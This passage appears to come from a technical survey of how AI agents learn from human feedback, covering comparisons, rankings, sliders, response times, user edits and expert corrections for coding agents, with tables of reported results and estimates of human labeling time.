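If we ask one of them at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives all three patches the same reward and predicts 50 percent for every pair.

Wang and colleagues therefore use a different goal for such cases, the **von Neumann winner**, which is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. Such a policy always exists if it may choose at random. In the example, it picks each patch a third of the time. Against A, it wins 1/2, 1/3 or 2/3 of comparisons when it picks A, B or C respectively, which averages to one half. A policy that always picked the same patch would lose two-thirds of its comparisons against one of the others.

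The agent can find the von Neumann winner by playing against a copy of itself. Both copies attempt the task, the overseer picks the better result, and the winning copy gets a reward of 1 and the other 0. Wang and colleagues proved that this works with existing algorithms if her preference depends only on how the attempts end, for example on the finished patches. But she has to judge every pair of runs, whereas the interface for Bradley–Terry preferences could skip most questions. The von Neumann winner also doesn't account for how much better one result is than another, so it can be a policy that usually wins narrowly rather than one that occasionally wins by a lot.

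### Asking only when reward models disagree

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, worked out how much performance the agent loses by asking fewer questions. In each round, their agent makes one run with its latest policy and one with its previous policy. It then randomly draws reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and calculates how much the difference in reward between the two runs varies from one function to another. It asks the overseer to compare the runs only if the average variation exceeds a threshold.

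If the threshold is T^(−β) over T rounds, with β between 0 and 1/2, total regret against the best policy grows like T^(1−β) and the number of questions grows like T^(2β). The following values are for a million rounds and leave out all other factors.

| β | Comparisons | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Cutting the average regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many answers. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues showing that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. The omitted factors still include the flattest slope of the preference curve, so selecting questions this way doesn't solve the problem of wide reward ranges. The regret counts every run during training, so it matters a lot if the agent learns on live repairs but much less if it practices on copies.

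The most useful pair is one where some plausible reward functions clearly favor the first patch and others clearly favor the second. The programmer then finds the question easy, and her answer gives the agent nearly a full bit of information. If the agent already knows that two patches are equally good, it can't predict her answer, but it learns nothing from it because she chooses at random.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of selection with simulated users who had different preferences about how a car should drive. They scored how closely the learned reward function matched the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. After 20 questions, the score was 0.77 with selected questions and 0.64 with random ones.

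### Rankings of several attempts

An overseer can also rank K attempts at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which she picks the best attempt, then the best of the rest, and so on. With three patches worth 2, 1 and 0, the probability that she ranks them correctly is

e²/(e² + e + 1) · e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.67 · 0.73 ≈ 0.49

A ranking of five attempts has 120 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 6.9 bits, or about 1.4 bits per attempt. A comparison of two attempts carries at most one bit, or half a bit per attempt.

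Wang and colleagues proved that ranking K runs at a time can reduce the number of questions by a factor of about K when K is small. Their proof puts several copies of the same two runs into one list and treats each pair as an independent comparison. They concede that a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently, so the saving may only be a result of that assumption.

How many options a person ranks matters more than how many they are shown. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) found that showing more items doesn't improve the best achievable regret, but getting a longer ranking does. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that, in simulated driving and spacecraft landing, ranking three options taught the learner as much as picking the best of five.

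Developers often split a ranking into pairs and train on those, but this discards the joint structure of the ranking (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026). Choosing which attempts to rank is also harder than choosing a pair, because there are about 75 million ways to pick 5 attempts out of 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches random samples of these sets for the most informative ones.

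### Sliders and response times

Wilde and colleagues let users show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory by moving a slider. The slider's 21 positions let one answer carry up to 4.4 bits. After 20 selected questions in their driving simulation, the match was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 without it.

They then asked 18 people in one study and 14 in another to teach a robot how to serve a drink. Reward functions learned from the slider predicted people's later answers better than those learned from plain choices, which included an "about equal" option. But participants didn't rate the resulting robot behavior significantly higher, and they found plain choices slightly easier. The researchers suggest a more complex task may be needed to show a difference. People were also less precise than the simulated users. For the studies, the researchers set the noise in slider answers to 0.35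 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulation.

The time someone takes to choose also contains information about strength, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. With a suitable choice of units, this gives

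difference in reward = average answer / average response time

where an answer counts as +1 or −1. If the difference doubles from 5 to 10 in these units, the choices look practically the same, but the average response time falls by half.

Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for reward functions that are linear in known features, the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Their experiments used synthetic data and preferences between images. A programmer comparing a coding agent's patches may spend minutes reading logs before she starts to weigh the patches, and the method has to separate that reading time from the time she spends deciding.

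### When a score is worth more

A strict reviewer might give every patch two points less than a lenient one, although both prefer the same patch. Comparisons remove such differences between reviewers and avoid the drift that can occur in one reviewer's standards over time. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a milder bias, in which ratings keep the right order but distort how much better one option is than another.

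In their example, a reviewer gives a patch with true value r an average rating of r², on a scale from 0 to 1. Patches worth 0.1 and 0.2 receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. If the random noise stayed the same, detecting the gap would take about 11 times as many ratings.

Ji and colleagues proved that comparisons give a better guarantee than ratings when the ratings are strongly biased. They found no provable advantage for comparisons when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and noisy, so the case for comparisons depends on how people behave when giving feedback. They cite studies in which people chose fairly accurately among a few options, but they didn't run any of their own.

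Comparisons also don't show which improvements matter most. Suppose that, across three repairs, one version of the coding agent avoids deleting user data in one, and another version writes tidier code in the other two. The second version wins two of the three comparisons, although the programmer would much rather have the first. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm that learns only which of two answers is better can always find the preferred model, however many comparisons it gets.

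The Bradley–Terry model estimates importance from how consistently people choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that people will choose an answer that corrects a spelling mistake as consistently as one that corrects a medical error. Training data also usually contains only one comparison of any two answers, which isn't enough to measure consistency.

One study asked people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, rather than just which answer they preferred. It collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. In dollars, an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1. Participants reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing an answer.

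In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so people could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the amounts people would pay selected the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone. With ordinary training on the full data, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 percent). When each case was weighted by the amount people would pay, the rates were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. The model trained on choices alone did better on differences of style.

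## Human time and effort per label

A thousand comparisons can take an overseer anywhere from just over an hour to several months, depending on what she is comparing. Few studies have timed people while they supervised an agent, and most of those used tasks where each judgment takes seconds.

### Nine hours of comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing the agents the score. An annotator watched two clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and marked the better one or called them equal. At about 750 comparisons an hour, the full schedule of 6,800 took roughly nine hours. These comparisons covered less than 1 percent of the agent's practice.

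The annotators were contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning. They labeled a new batch about every six hours, or about 40 sessions over ten days. But in most of the experiments, a program that knew the game's score provided the labels, and the researchers calculated how long a person would have needed.

They also had demonstrations from an expert game tester. At the recorded speed, these took between 12 and 84 minutes per game.

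| Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons | Games |
|---|---|
| Large improvement | Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Q*bert |
| No significant difference | Beamrider, Breakout, Pong |
| Worse results | Enduro, possibly Seaquest |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress because random exploration almost never produced behavior worth preferring. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations led to better play than 6,800 without them. This took about three hours of human work, including the tester's 84 minutes of demonstrations, instead of nine. In Enduro, demonstrations held the agent back because the tester was a relatively poor player. Her games averaged 641 points, while agents trained only on comparisons reached about 1,600.

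Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. However, the rate of 750 comparisons an hour depends on the clips being very short. At 20 seconds per turn, as assumed earlier, comparing two 50-turn repairs takes 33 minutes, so 6,800 of these comparisons would take about 3,800 hours.

### Physical and mental workload

An hour of one kind of supervision can also be more tiring than an hour of another. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) asked 12 people to compare simulated motions of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. They then rated the physical demand of the task on the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire whose scales usually run from 0 to 100, and their average score was 3.8. In an earlier study, 12 other people gave corrective demonstrations by moving a robot's arm by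 hand, and their average score was 31.7.

The difference in overall workload was smaller (17.4 against 24.2) and could easily be due to chance. Without the physical item, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons therefore spared people physical effort, but there is no good evidence that they were less mentally demanding. With only 12 people per cohort, differences between the groups could also have affected the scores. A programmer who works at a keyboard either way would save little physical effort by switching to comparisons.

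A program can also reduce the burden by doing most of the demonstrating. In *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, March 2026), a person demonstrates a task once and divides the recording into stages. The program, called the "assistant expert", then locates the objects in new camera images and adapts the recorded motion to their positions. It provides most of the remaining demonstrations and later takes turns with the policy in training. The person takes over only when the task is about to fail.

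Ten participants tried the method on two simulated tasks, and five of them also used it on two tasks with a real robot arm, one of which was hanging a cup on a holder. People performed nine to ten times fewer actions than with standard interactive methods, and the trained policies' average success rates were within 4 percentage points of those methods' rates. Workload scores fell by a little more than half on every task, for example from 62.5 to 28.8 for hanging the cup.

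The person's workload probably fell less than the number of actions, because they still have to watch every run. Zhang, Tang and colleagues aimed to reduce active operation rather than monitoring, and they didn't report hours saved. After 30 runs, the policy did slightly worse than the assistant on both simulated tasks, and it did better only with 50 or more. For a coding agent, the assistant would have to be another model.

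### Mistakes in demonstrations and in comparisons

To demonstrate a task, a person has to control every action while keeping several aims in mind. Someone guiding a robot that holds a full cup may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a laptop. An agent that assumes the demonstration shows exactly what she wants will conclude that she doesn't care about the laptop.

A comparison doesn't require the annotator to perform the task, so mistakes in performing it matter less, but she can still click the wrong clip or judge by the wrong standard. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators mislabeled between 5 and 10 percent of their comparisons. In simulations, similar error rates did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

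Annotators did more lasting damage when they judged by a standard other than the game's score, because more comparisons from the same person would only have reinforced the wrong goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

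Demonstrations and comparisons produce different errors, so one can fill gaps left by the other. Merker and colleagues' method first estimates which aims the demonstrations served consistently. It keeps what the robot learned about those aims, treats the neglected ones as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. The person then compares motions that differ in how well they serve the neglected aims. An explanation can help her see what to look at, such as the distance to a laptop.

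In simulation, starting this way improved the learned behavior by 13 percent on average after five questions, compared with standard question selection. In the study with 12 participants, both the corrected starting point and the explanations helped the robot recover the intended reward. The explanations also lowered workload and made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers specified which aim had been neglected, which the robot would normally have to identify itself.

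Directing a person's attention to one aim can also make her ignore the others. When the simulated demonstrations had neglected only one aim, the results with explanations improved at first and then declined. If the person judges only the distance to the laptop, the system can't learn from her answers how much spilled coffee she would accept to increase that distance. One participant said she wasn't sure how much priority to give the named aim over the others.

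### What a person's reliability changes

An agent can account for random mistakes if it knows how often a person makes them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe reliability with a coefficient β. For a choice c from a set of options,

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r is the reward the person has in mind and the sum runs over all the options. With β = 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large β she always picks the best option. For two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

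Overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose the programmer picks the worse of two patches whose rewards differ by one unit, and the agent is deciding whether the difference is +1 or −1. Her answer shifts the odds toward the wrong conclusion by a factor of e^β, which is 2.7 if the agent assumes β = 1 and 148 if it assumes β = 5. If her true β is 1, she makes this mistake 27 percent of the time, so an agent that assumes β = 5 will often become nearly certain of the wrong conclusion. Underestimating β makes the agent more cautious than necessary, but when a person never makes mistakes, her true reward function still fits her answers best.

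Reliability also determines which form of supervision is more informative. In one example, a programmer can repair a bug in 100 ways, and four reward functions are equally likely to describe what she wants. Each function gives one point to a different repair and nothing to the other 99, so 96 of the repairs give no information about what she wants. She can either demonstrate one of the 100 repairs or compare two of the four that can earn a point.

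| Reliability β | Information in a demonstration | Information in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 3 | 0.24 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 5 | 1.1 bits | 0.47 bits |

An unreliable demonstrator usually picks one of the 96 uninformative repairs. The comparison leaves those out, so even an unreliable answer is relevant to the question. A reliable demonstrator picks the best of all 100 repairs, which gives more information than any single comparison can. Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated navigation tasks, where demonstrations were more informative at high values of β and comparisons at low ones. In practice, β will also differ between the two forms, because comparing is often easier than demonstrating.

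To estimate β, the researchers gave people known goals and checked how well their demonstrations and comparisons served those goals. Seven users each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals in a grid world with slippery controls. The agent learned more accurately from demonstrations when it used fitted values of β instead of assuming β = 1. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the agent could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

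Seven people are too few to show how much reliability varies in general. A programmer may also pursue an assigned goal less carefully than one she chose herself. A single coefficient, β, can't describe every bias. In simulations, fitting β helped with people who were shortsighted, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

### Tests of several feedback types

Combining different kinds of feedback might help if people make different mistakes in each. In 2025 tests, Metz and colleagues trained reward models on six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description here assigns a reward to a group of similar states and actions. The ten environments included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving.

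Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations were best in a swimming task. Descriptions were also less affected by added noise. Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single type on one running robot, but no better than the average type on a two-legged walker.

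A program generated all the feedback, and every type had 10,000 examples. The ranking of feedback types could be quite different if each had received equal hours of human work. A person would need about 13 hours to make 10,000 comparisons at 750 an hour, assuming the clips take no longer to judge. A person might never manage 10,000 demonstrations of how to move a humanoid's joints. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are also hard to collect from people.

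Beierling and Vollmer (2024), in *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning*, tested a combination of feedback types with 33 participants, who taught a robot arm to play minigolf by judging 40 pairs of strokes. Fifteen participants could only state preferences, while the other 18 could also mark a stroke as one to follow or avoid, demonstrate a stroke, return to an earlier one, and adjust the robot's speed or how much it experimented.

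The robots in the second group hit the hole significantly more often, and the participants were more satisfied (4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Demonstrations made up only 0.67 percent of uses of the added inputs, and only a quarter of the participants tried them. People may have avoided the effort of moving the arm, but a single demonstration can also replace many other inputs. The study can't show which input caused the improvement, because everyone in the group had all of them.

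### Choosing a question by its cost

An agent that can ask several types of question could pick the one it expects to learn the most from. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposed this rule for any feedback that we can model as a choice, and found that it worked best to start with demonstrations and then use comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proved that this order gives at least as much information as the reverse. The agent can choose questions about whatever the demonstrations left unclear, but a demonstration doesn't adapt to earlier answers.

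Ghosal and colleagues object that starting with demonstrations is a poor general rule, since demonstrations may be the less informative type when the person giving feedback is unreliable. This is consistent with the theorem, because they question whether to collect demonstrations at all. The theorem concerns only the order in which to collect both types.

None of these rules takes time into account. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, divide the expected information by the expected cost:

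information rate = expected bits from the answer / expected cost of the answer

One study timed crowdworkers as they judged whether words were positive or negative, then used simulated annotators to find out how many answers a classifier needed to reach 75 percent accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

| Question | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
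|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose questions by their information rate, learning time fell by more than 57 percent compared with labels alone. The time saved depends on how quickly people can read the options. Four words take a moment to read, while a programmer would need over an hour to read four 50-turn repairs. Most of her time would then go to reading, and ranking the repairs afterward would add little.

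A person may also decline to answer. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, include this in their method for a robot that learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. It can ask for approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrations, among other formats, and picks the format with the highest score:

ψ / (V · cost) + √( log t / (n + ε) )

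Here ψ is the probability that the person answers in that format, t is the current round, n is how often the robot has received that format, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. V measures the mismatch between the feedback so far and what the robot's model predicts after training on it. The paper calls V the information gain, although a larger V lowers the score. The second term makes the robot occasionally try formats it has rarely used.

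Suppose a programmer answers 90 percent of requests for approval, at a cost of 1, and 30 percent of requests for a demonstration, at a cost of 5. If V is the same for both, the first term is 15 times as large for approval as for a demonstration. Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method only in simulation and assumed that the costs are known and all feedback is accurate.

The best type of question may change during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that fatigue can make people less reliable, which would favor comparisons later in a session. However, *QUIVER* (2026), which presents a method for choosing questions by their value relative to the effort they require when a design has several competing goals, suggests that questions requiring more effort may be worthwhile late in a language model's training. Most answers are good by then, and a simple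 comparison may not reveal the remaining differences. This suggestion has not been tested on language models.

### One edit read in three ways

Users of writing and coding assistants often correct the output because they need it for their own work. These edits cost the developer no additional human time. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that the same edit can serve as three kinds of supervision. Suppose the agent writes a patch y and the programmer changes it to y′. The developer can treat

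- y′ as a supervised label, and train the agent to produce it;
- the pair as a preference for y′ over y;
- the amount of editing as a cost, and train the agent to keep it low.

The researchers measure regret against the policy that minimizes expected editing cost plus a penalty of strength λ for departing from the original model. They assume that the programmer tends to edit toward answers this policy favors, and that she has at least a chance γ of turning any patch into the best one in a single edit. The numbers of edits below, which omit constants, are enough for a regret of ε, except that the first row has an extra error.

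| Reading of the edit | Edits needed | When it has the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised label | log(\|Π\|/δ) / ε², with an extra error of order min(η · D, η̄ · √D) | The extra error is below ε |
| Preference | C_pref · log(\|Π\|/δ) / (λ² · s² · ε²) | The logged pairs cover the relevant differences well |
| Cost | [ log(\|Π\|/δ) + C_cost · d · log(\|F\|/δ) ] / ε² | The other two do badly, the log covers the best answers, and costs follow a simple rule |

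As before, Π is the set of candidate policies and δ is the permitted risk of bad luck.

In the first row, D is the distance between the original model's answers and the best policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor η is 1 − γ for the least favorable request, and η̄ is a kind of average of 1 − γ over all requests. If D is 0.4 and the programmer has a 90 percent chance of producing the best patch for any request (γ = 0.9), the extra error is of order 0.04. If she usually fixes only the most annoying flaw and γ is 0.1, the extra error can be of order 0.36. More edits of the same kind don't reduce this error, because the agent copies patches she left half finished.

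The preference reading avoids this problem because a half-finished patch can still be better than the original. Its bound instead contains s, the slope of the preference curve at the largest difference in reward that the candidates allow. The number of edits can therefore grow exponentially with that difference, as in the earlier bounds for comparisons. C_pref is large when candidate policies would produce pairs of patches that are rare in the log.

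The cost reading requires a model that predicts how much the programmer will edit a patch. F is the set of candidate models and d is their eluder dimension, which is small when the cost follows a simple rule, such as one based on patch length and a few style features. C_cost is the average squared ratio between the best policy's probability of an answer and the original model's. If the best policy always writes a kind of patch that the original model writes 1 percent of the time, C_cost is about 100.

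Misra and colleagues tested the first two readings on summaries, with 20,000 logged edits, and on emails, with 10,000. They left out the cost reading because it was hard to implement. Language models simulated the users. A "strong" user edited the text to satisfy all of its preferences, while a "weak" user addressed only some of them at a time. After training on one user's edits, each agent wrote 200 texts for a strong user. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to the length of the agent's text, so lower is better.

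| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised labels | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

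As the theory predicts, supervised labels lost most of their benefit when the training edits came from the weak user. Preferences did better than labels in that case, but training on preferences was worse than no training for summaries with the strong user's edits. Training on both losses together worked very well for summaries but hardly helped for emails with the weak user's edits.

The last method trains three policies, one on labels, one on preferences and one on both, and tries all three during use. It increasingly relies on the one whose texts need the least editing. It was never the best in any column, but its largest gap to the best method was only 0.159, about the same as the 0.161 for training on both losses together. With a different language model as the test user, these gaps were 0.086 and 0.096.

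The simulated users worked through every text, but real users may not. A programmer in a hurry might accept a faulty patch without reading it. The log would then record an edit of zero, and the fault would not show up in any of the three readings.

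## Experiments with software agents and robots

In theory, corrections help most when a student can't fully copy its expert and when demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Both conditions probably hold for small language models that repair code and for robots that learn from people. Since 2025, several teams have compared demonstrations with corrections on such tasks.

### Handing a repair to a stronger model

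In the method of Lauffer and colleagues, the student begins a repair and a stronger model finishes it. They call the resulting runs **on-policy expert corrections**. The procedure has six steps:

1. For each bug, software picks a random turn between 0 and 30 for the handover.
2. The student works on the bug until that turn.
3. The software rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, and the expert continues to the end. Its instructions don't mention that another model took the earlier turns.
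4. Unit tests check the patch, and the developer discards every run that fails them. Runs that the student finished before the handover also drop out.
5. A filter removes runs in which the agent repeated exactly the same action three times in a row, or issued 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
6. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the history as context, but it doesn't learn to repeat them.

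With DAgger, the expert would supply one command at every turn. Lauffer gives two practical reasons against this in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. Unit tests need a finished patch, so they can't check a single command. The expert would also have to process the whole history again at every turn, whereas with a handover it does so only once. But with a handover the developer loses DAgger's guarantee, because most states after it result from the expert's actions.

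The researchers trained student models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had already learned from thousands of demonstrations. They tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Compared with ordinary imitation on about the same number of runs, corrections raised the share of solved tasks by a relative 14 percent for the smaller student and 13 percent for the larger one. The absolute numbers for the larger student were as follows:

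| Additional training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 demonstrations and 961 corrections | 39.0% |
| 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrections | 40.0% |

The mixture with 961 of each solved 23 more tasks than 2,000 demonstrations did. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so the evidence from this student alone is modest. However, the smaller student improved by a similar proportion. The corrected runs contained fewer expert turns than full demonstrations because the student played the first part of each run, so the advantage of corrections would be larger if we counted labeled states instead of runs.

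In early experiments, combining demonstrations and corrections worked better than using either alone. This fits Li and Zhang's theory that demonstrations first teach the agent to get far enough for corrections to be useful.

Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the student's vectors with the expert's. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly, even though the students had trained on this expert's demonstrations. The distance also grows when a student fixes the problem in a different but valid way, so it doesn't measure mistakes alone.

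If that drift makes corrections valuable, corrections from late handovers should help more than those from early ones. The researchers trained the larger student on three equal-sized sets of corrections, each mixed with the same number of demonstrations. It solved 31.0 percent of the tasks after training on handovers at turns 0–6, 32.4 percent for turns 7–15 and 32.6 percent for turns 16–30. The trend is in the expected direction, but the difference between the earliest and latest handovers is eight tasks out of 500.

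### Successful runs that made the student worse

Training data is easier to get from the students' own successful work. Lauffer and colleagues let the students attempt the training tasks alone and kept only the runs that passed all the unit tests. Training on these runs helped the smaller student only slightly and made the larger one much worse.

Training on the student's own turns in the corrected runs was similarly harmful. The larger student solved 40.0 percent of the tasks when it trained only on the expert's turns, but 31.8 percent when it trained on both, which eliminated almost the entire gain. Without the repetition filter, it solved 36.4 percent, although the filter had removed fewer than 4 percent of the runs.

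Every run the filter removed had passed the tests. An agent can read the same file in small pieces for dozens of turns and still fix an easy bug. Training on that run includes dozens of nearly identical examples of a bad habit. This is another case of the credit assignment problem, which Lauffer and colleagues expect to affect reinforcement learning too, although there the failed runs with the same habit would count against the habit.

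### Taking turns within a run

Li and colleagues used a method closer to DAgger. The teacher labels every turn. It also plays all the turns in the first round, about 80 percent in the second and about 60 percent in the last three, and the student plays the rest. In a second version, the student plays up to 40 turns and then the teacher finishes the run, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method.

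The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, without 34 tasks that the researchers couldn't set up.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome rewards (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | **27.3%** | **29.8%** |

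Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation, the best of the existing methods, by 3.9 and 3.6 points. The comparison is well matched, since both methods collected 512 runs in each of five rounds, from the same tasks and with the same training settings. Distillation also had access to the teacher's probability for every token. Mixing needs only the text of the teacher's commands, so it works with teacher models whose probabilities are unavailable.

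The comparison with demonstrations is less even. The teacher attempted each of the 2,338 training tasks once, and the student trained on only the 684 runs that passed the tests. The mixed runs only had to end in a valid patch, whether or not it worked, so many more of them could be used. In a separate test with equal amounts of training data, mixing reached 26 percent on a sample of 100 benchmark tasks, while demonstrations peaked at 20 percent and then fell to 19. The larger amount of data therefore probably doesn't fully explain the advantage of mixing.

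Outcome rewards had the least favorable conditions. The GRPO student practiced on only 293 tasks, which others had selected for moderate difficulty, so its poor result shows little about what outcome rewards could achieve with all 2,338 tasks.

The experiment supports one part of the theory quite directly. Li and colleagues measured how far the student's token probabilities were from the teacher's in states the student had reached on its own. With demonstrations, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas with mixing it stayed near 0.10.

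The experiment does not test DAgger's guarantee, which holds only if the teacher's share of the actions approaches zero. The teacher still took 60 percent of the turns at the end, and the student acted for only 1.7 turns in a row on average, so it rarely had to deal with a long series of its own mistakes during training.

That may even have helped. In on-policy distillation the student acts alone, and a weak student soon gets into states from which it can learn little. With about 3,000 training samples, the mixed method solved 20 of the 100 sample tasks and distillation solved 13. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) points out that a student's early errors can also lead to histories in which the teacher is less reliable. The classical bounds do not account for this, because they define success as matching the expert and assume that she can give a useful answer in any state.

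Good demonstrations can shorten this weak phase. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on competition math before applying on-policy distillation. When the teacher had rewritten a quarter of the earlier training solutions, one round of distillation raised accuracy from 43.9 to 54.9 percent. Without those solutions, accuracy first fell from 41.2 to 26.7 percent and took four rounds to reach 54.2. For code repair and other agent tasks, they also used runs that a student had started and the teacher had finished. Their final model solved 30.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, twice as much as the next best small model they tested. It also differed from those models in its pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much these runs contributed.

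In all of these software experiments the expert was a model, so its labels required computation instead of human hours. If a programmer had taken the teacher's place in Li and colleagues' experiment and labeled every turn of the 2,560 runs, she would have needed about 2,300 hours, or more than a working year, assuming 40 turns per run, 20 seconds to read each turn and a minute to write each command.

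The students were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model was available to teach them. A developer training the strongest model has no such teacher. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that the teacher could instead be a human expert, or the same model given more computation or hints about the solution, but they didn't test any of these.

### Supervising some turns more than others

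On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on every token of every turn. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dense Is Not Enough* that this feedback shouldn't be spread evenly across a long task.

The researchers first tested how often a teacher's advice helps. At selected turns, they restored the state and let the student continue for three turns, once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and once without. The teacher then scored each continuation by the probability it assigned to the student's words. In 37 percent of 286 cases, the hint did not help or made the continuation worse.

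Disagreement was a poor guide to where a hint would help. Only a third of the runs had their most useful hint at the turn where student and teacher disagreed most. We would expect this from the theory of recoverability. For example, two programmers may disagree strongly about which search command to use even though both commands find the file, while a small disagreement about a file path can ruin the repair.

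Sun and colleagues built a training method, LENS-OPD, around this result. It begins with short runs and allows longer ones as the student's choices at the last permitted turn get closer to the teacher's. In each run, it tests a hint in the same way at the turn where the student and teacher disagree most. If the hint helps, the student learns to act without it as it did with it. Within that turn, training gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student prefers something else. If the hint doesn't help, the run receives ordinary distillation.

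The table shows success rates for two students taught by a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Tasks | 1.7 billion, even supervision | 1.7 billion, LENS-OPD | 4 billion, even supervision | 4 billion, LENS-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 36.4% | 47.9% | 42.8% | 52.4% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 9.6% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| Science experiments in a text world (ScienceWorld) | 14.3% | 16.9% | 20.5% | 23.4% |

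On the household tasks, the larger student even outperformed its teacher, which succeeded 49.3 percent of the time. Results on the science tasks were more mixed. The smaller student completed more of them, but its average score, which includes partial credit, fell from 42.1 to 35.8. A competing method that also tests the teacher's advice before using it did better with the larger student, at 26.8 percent.

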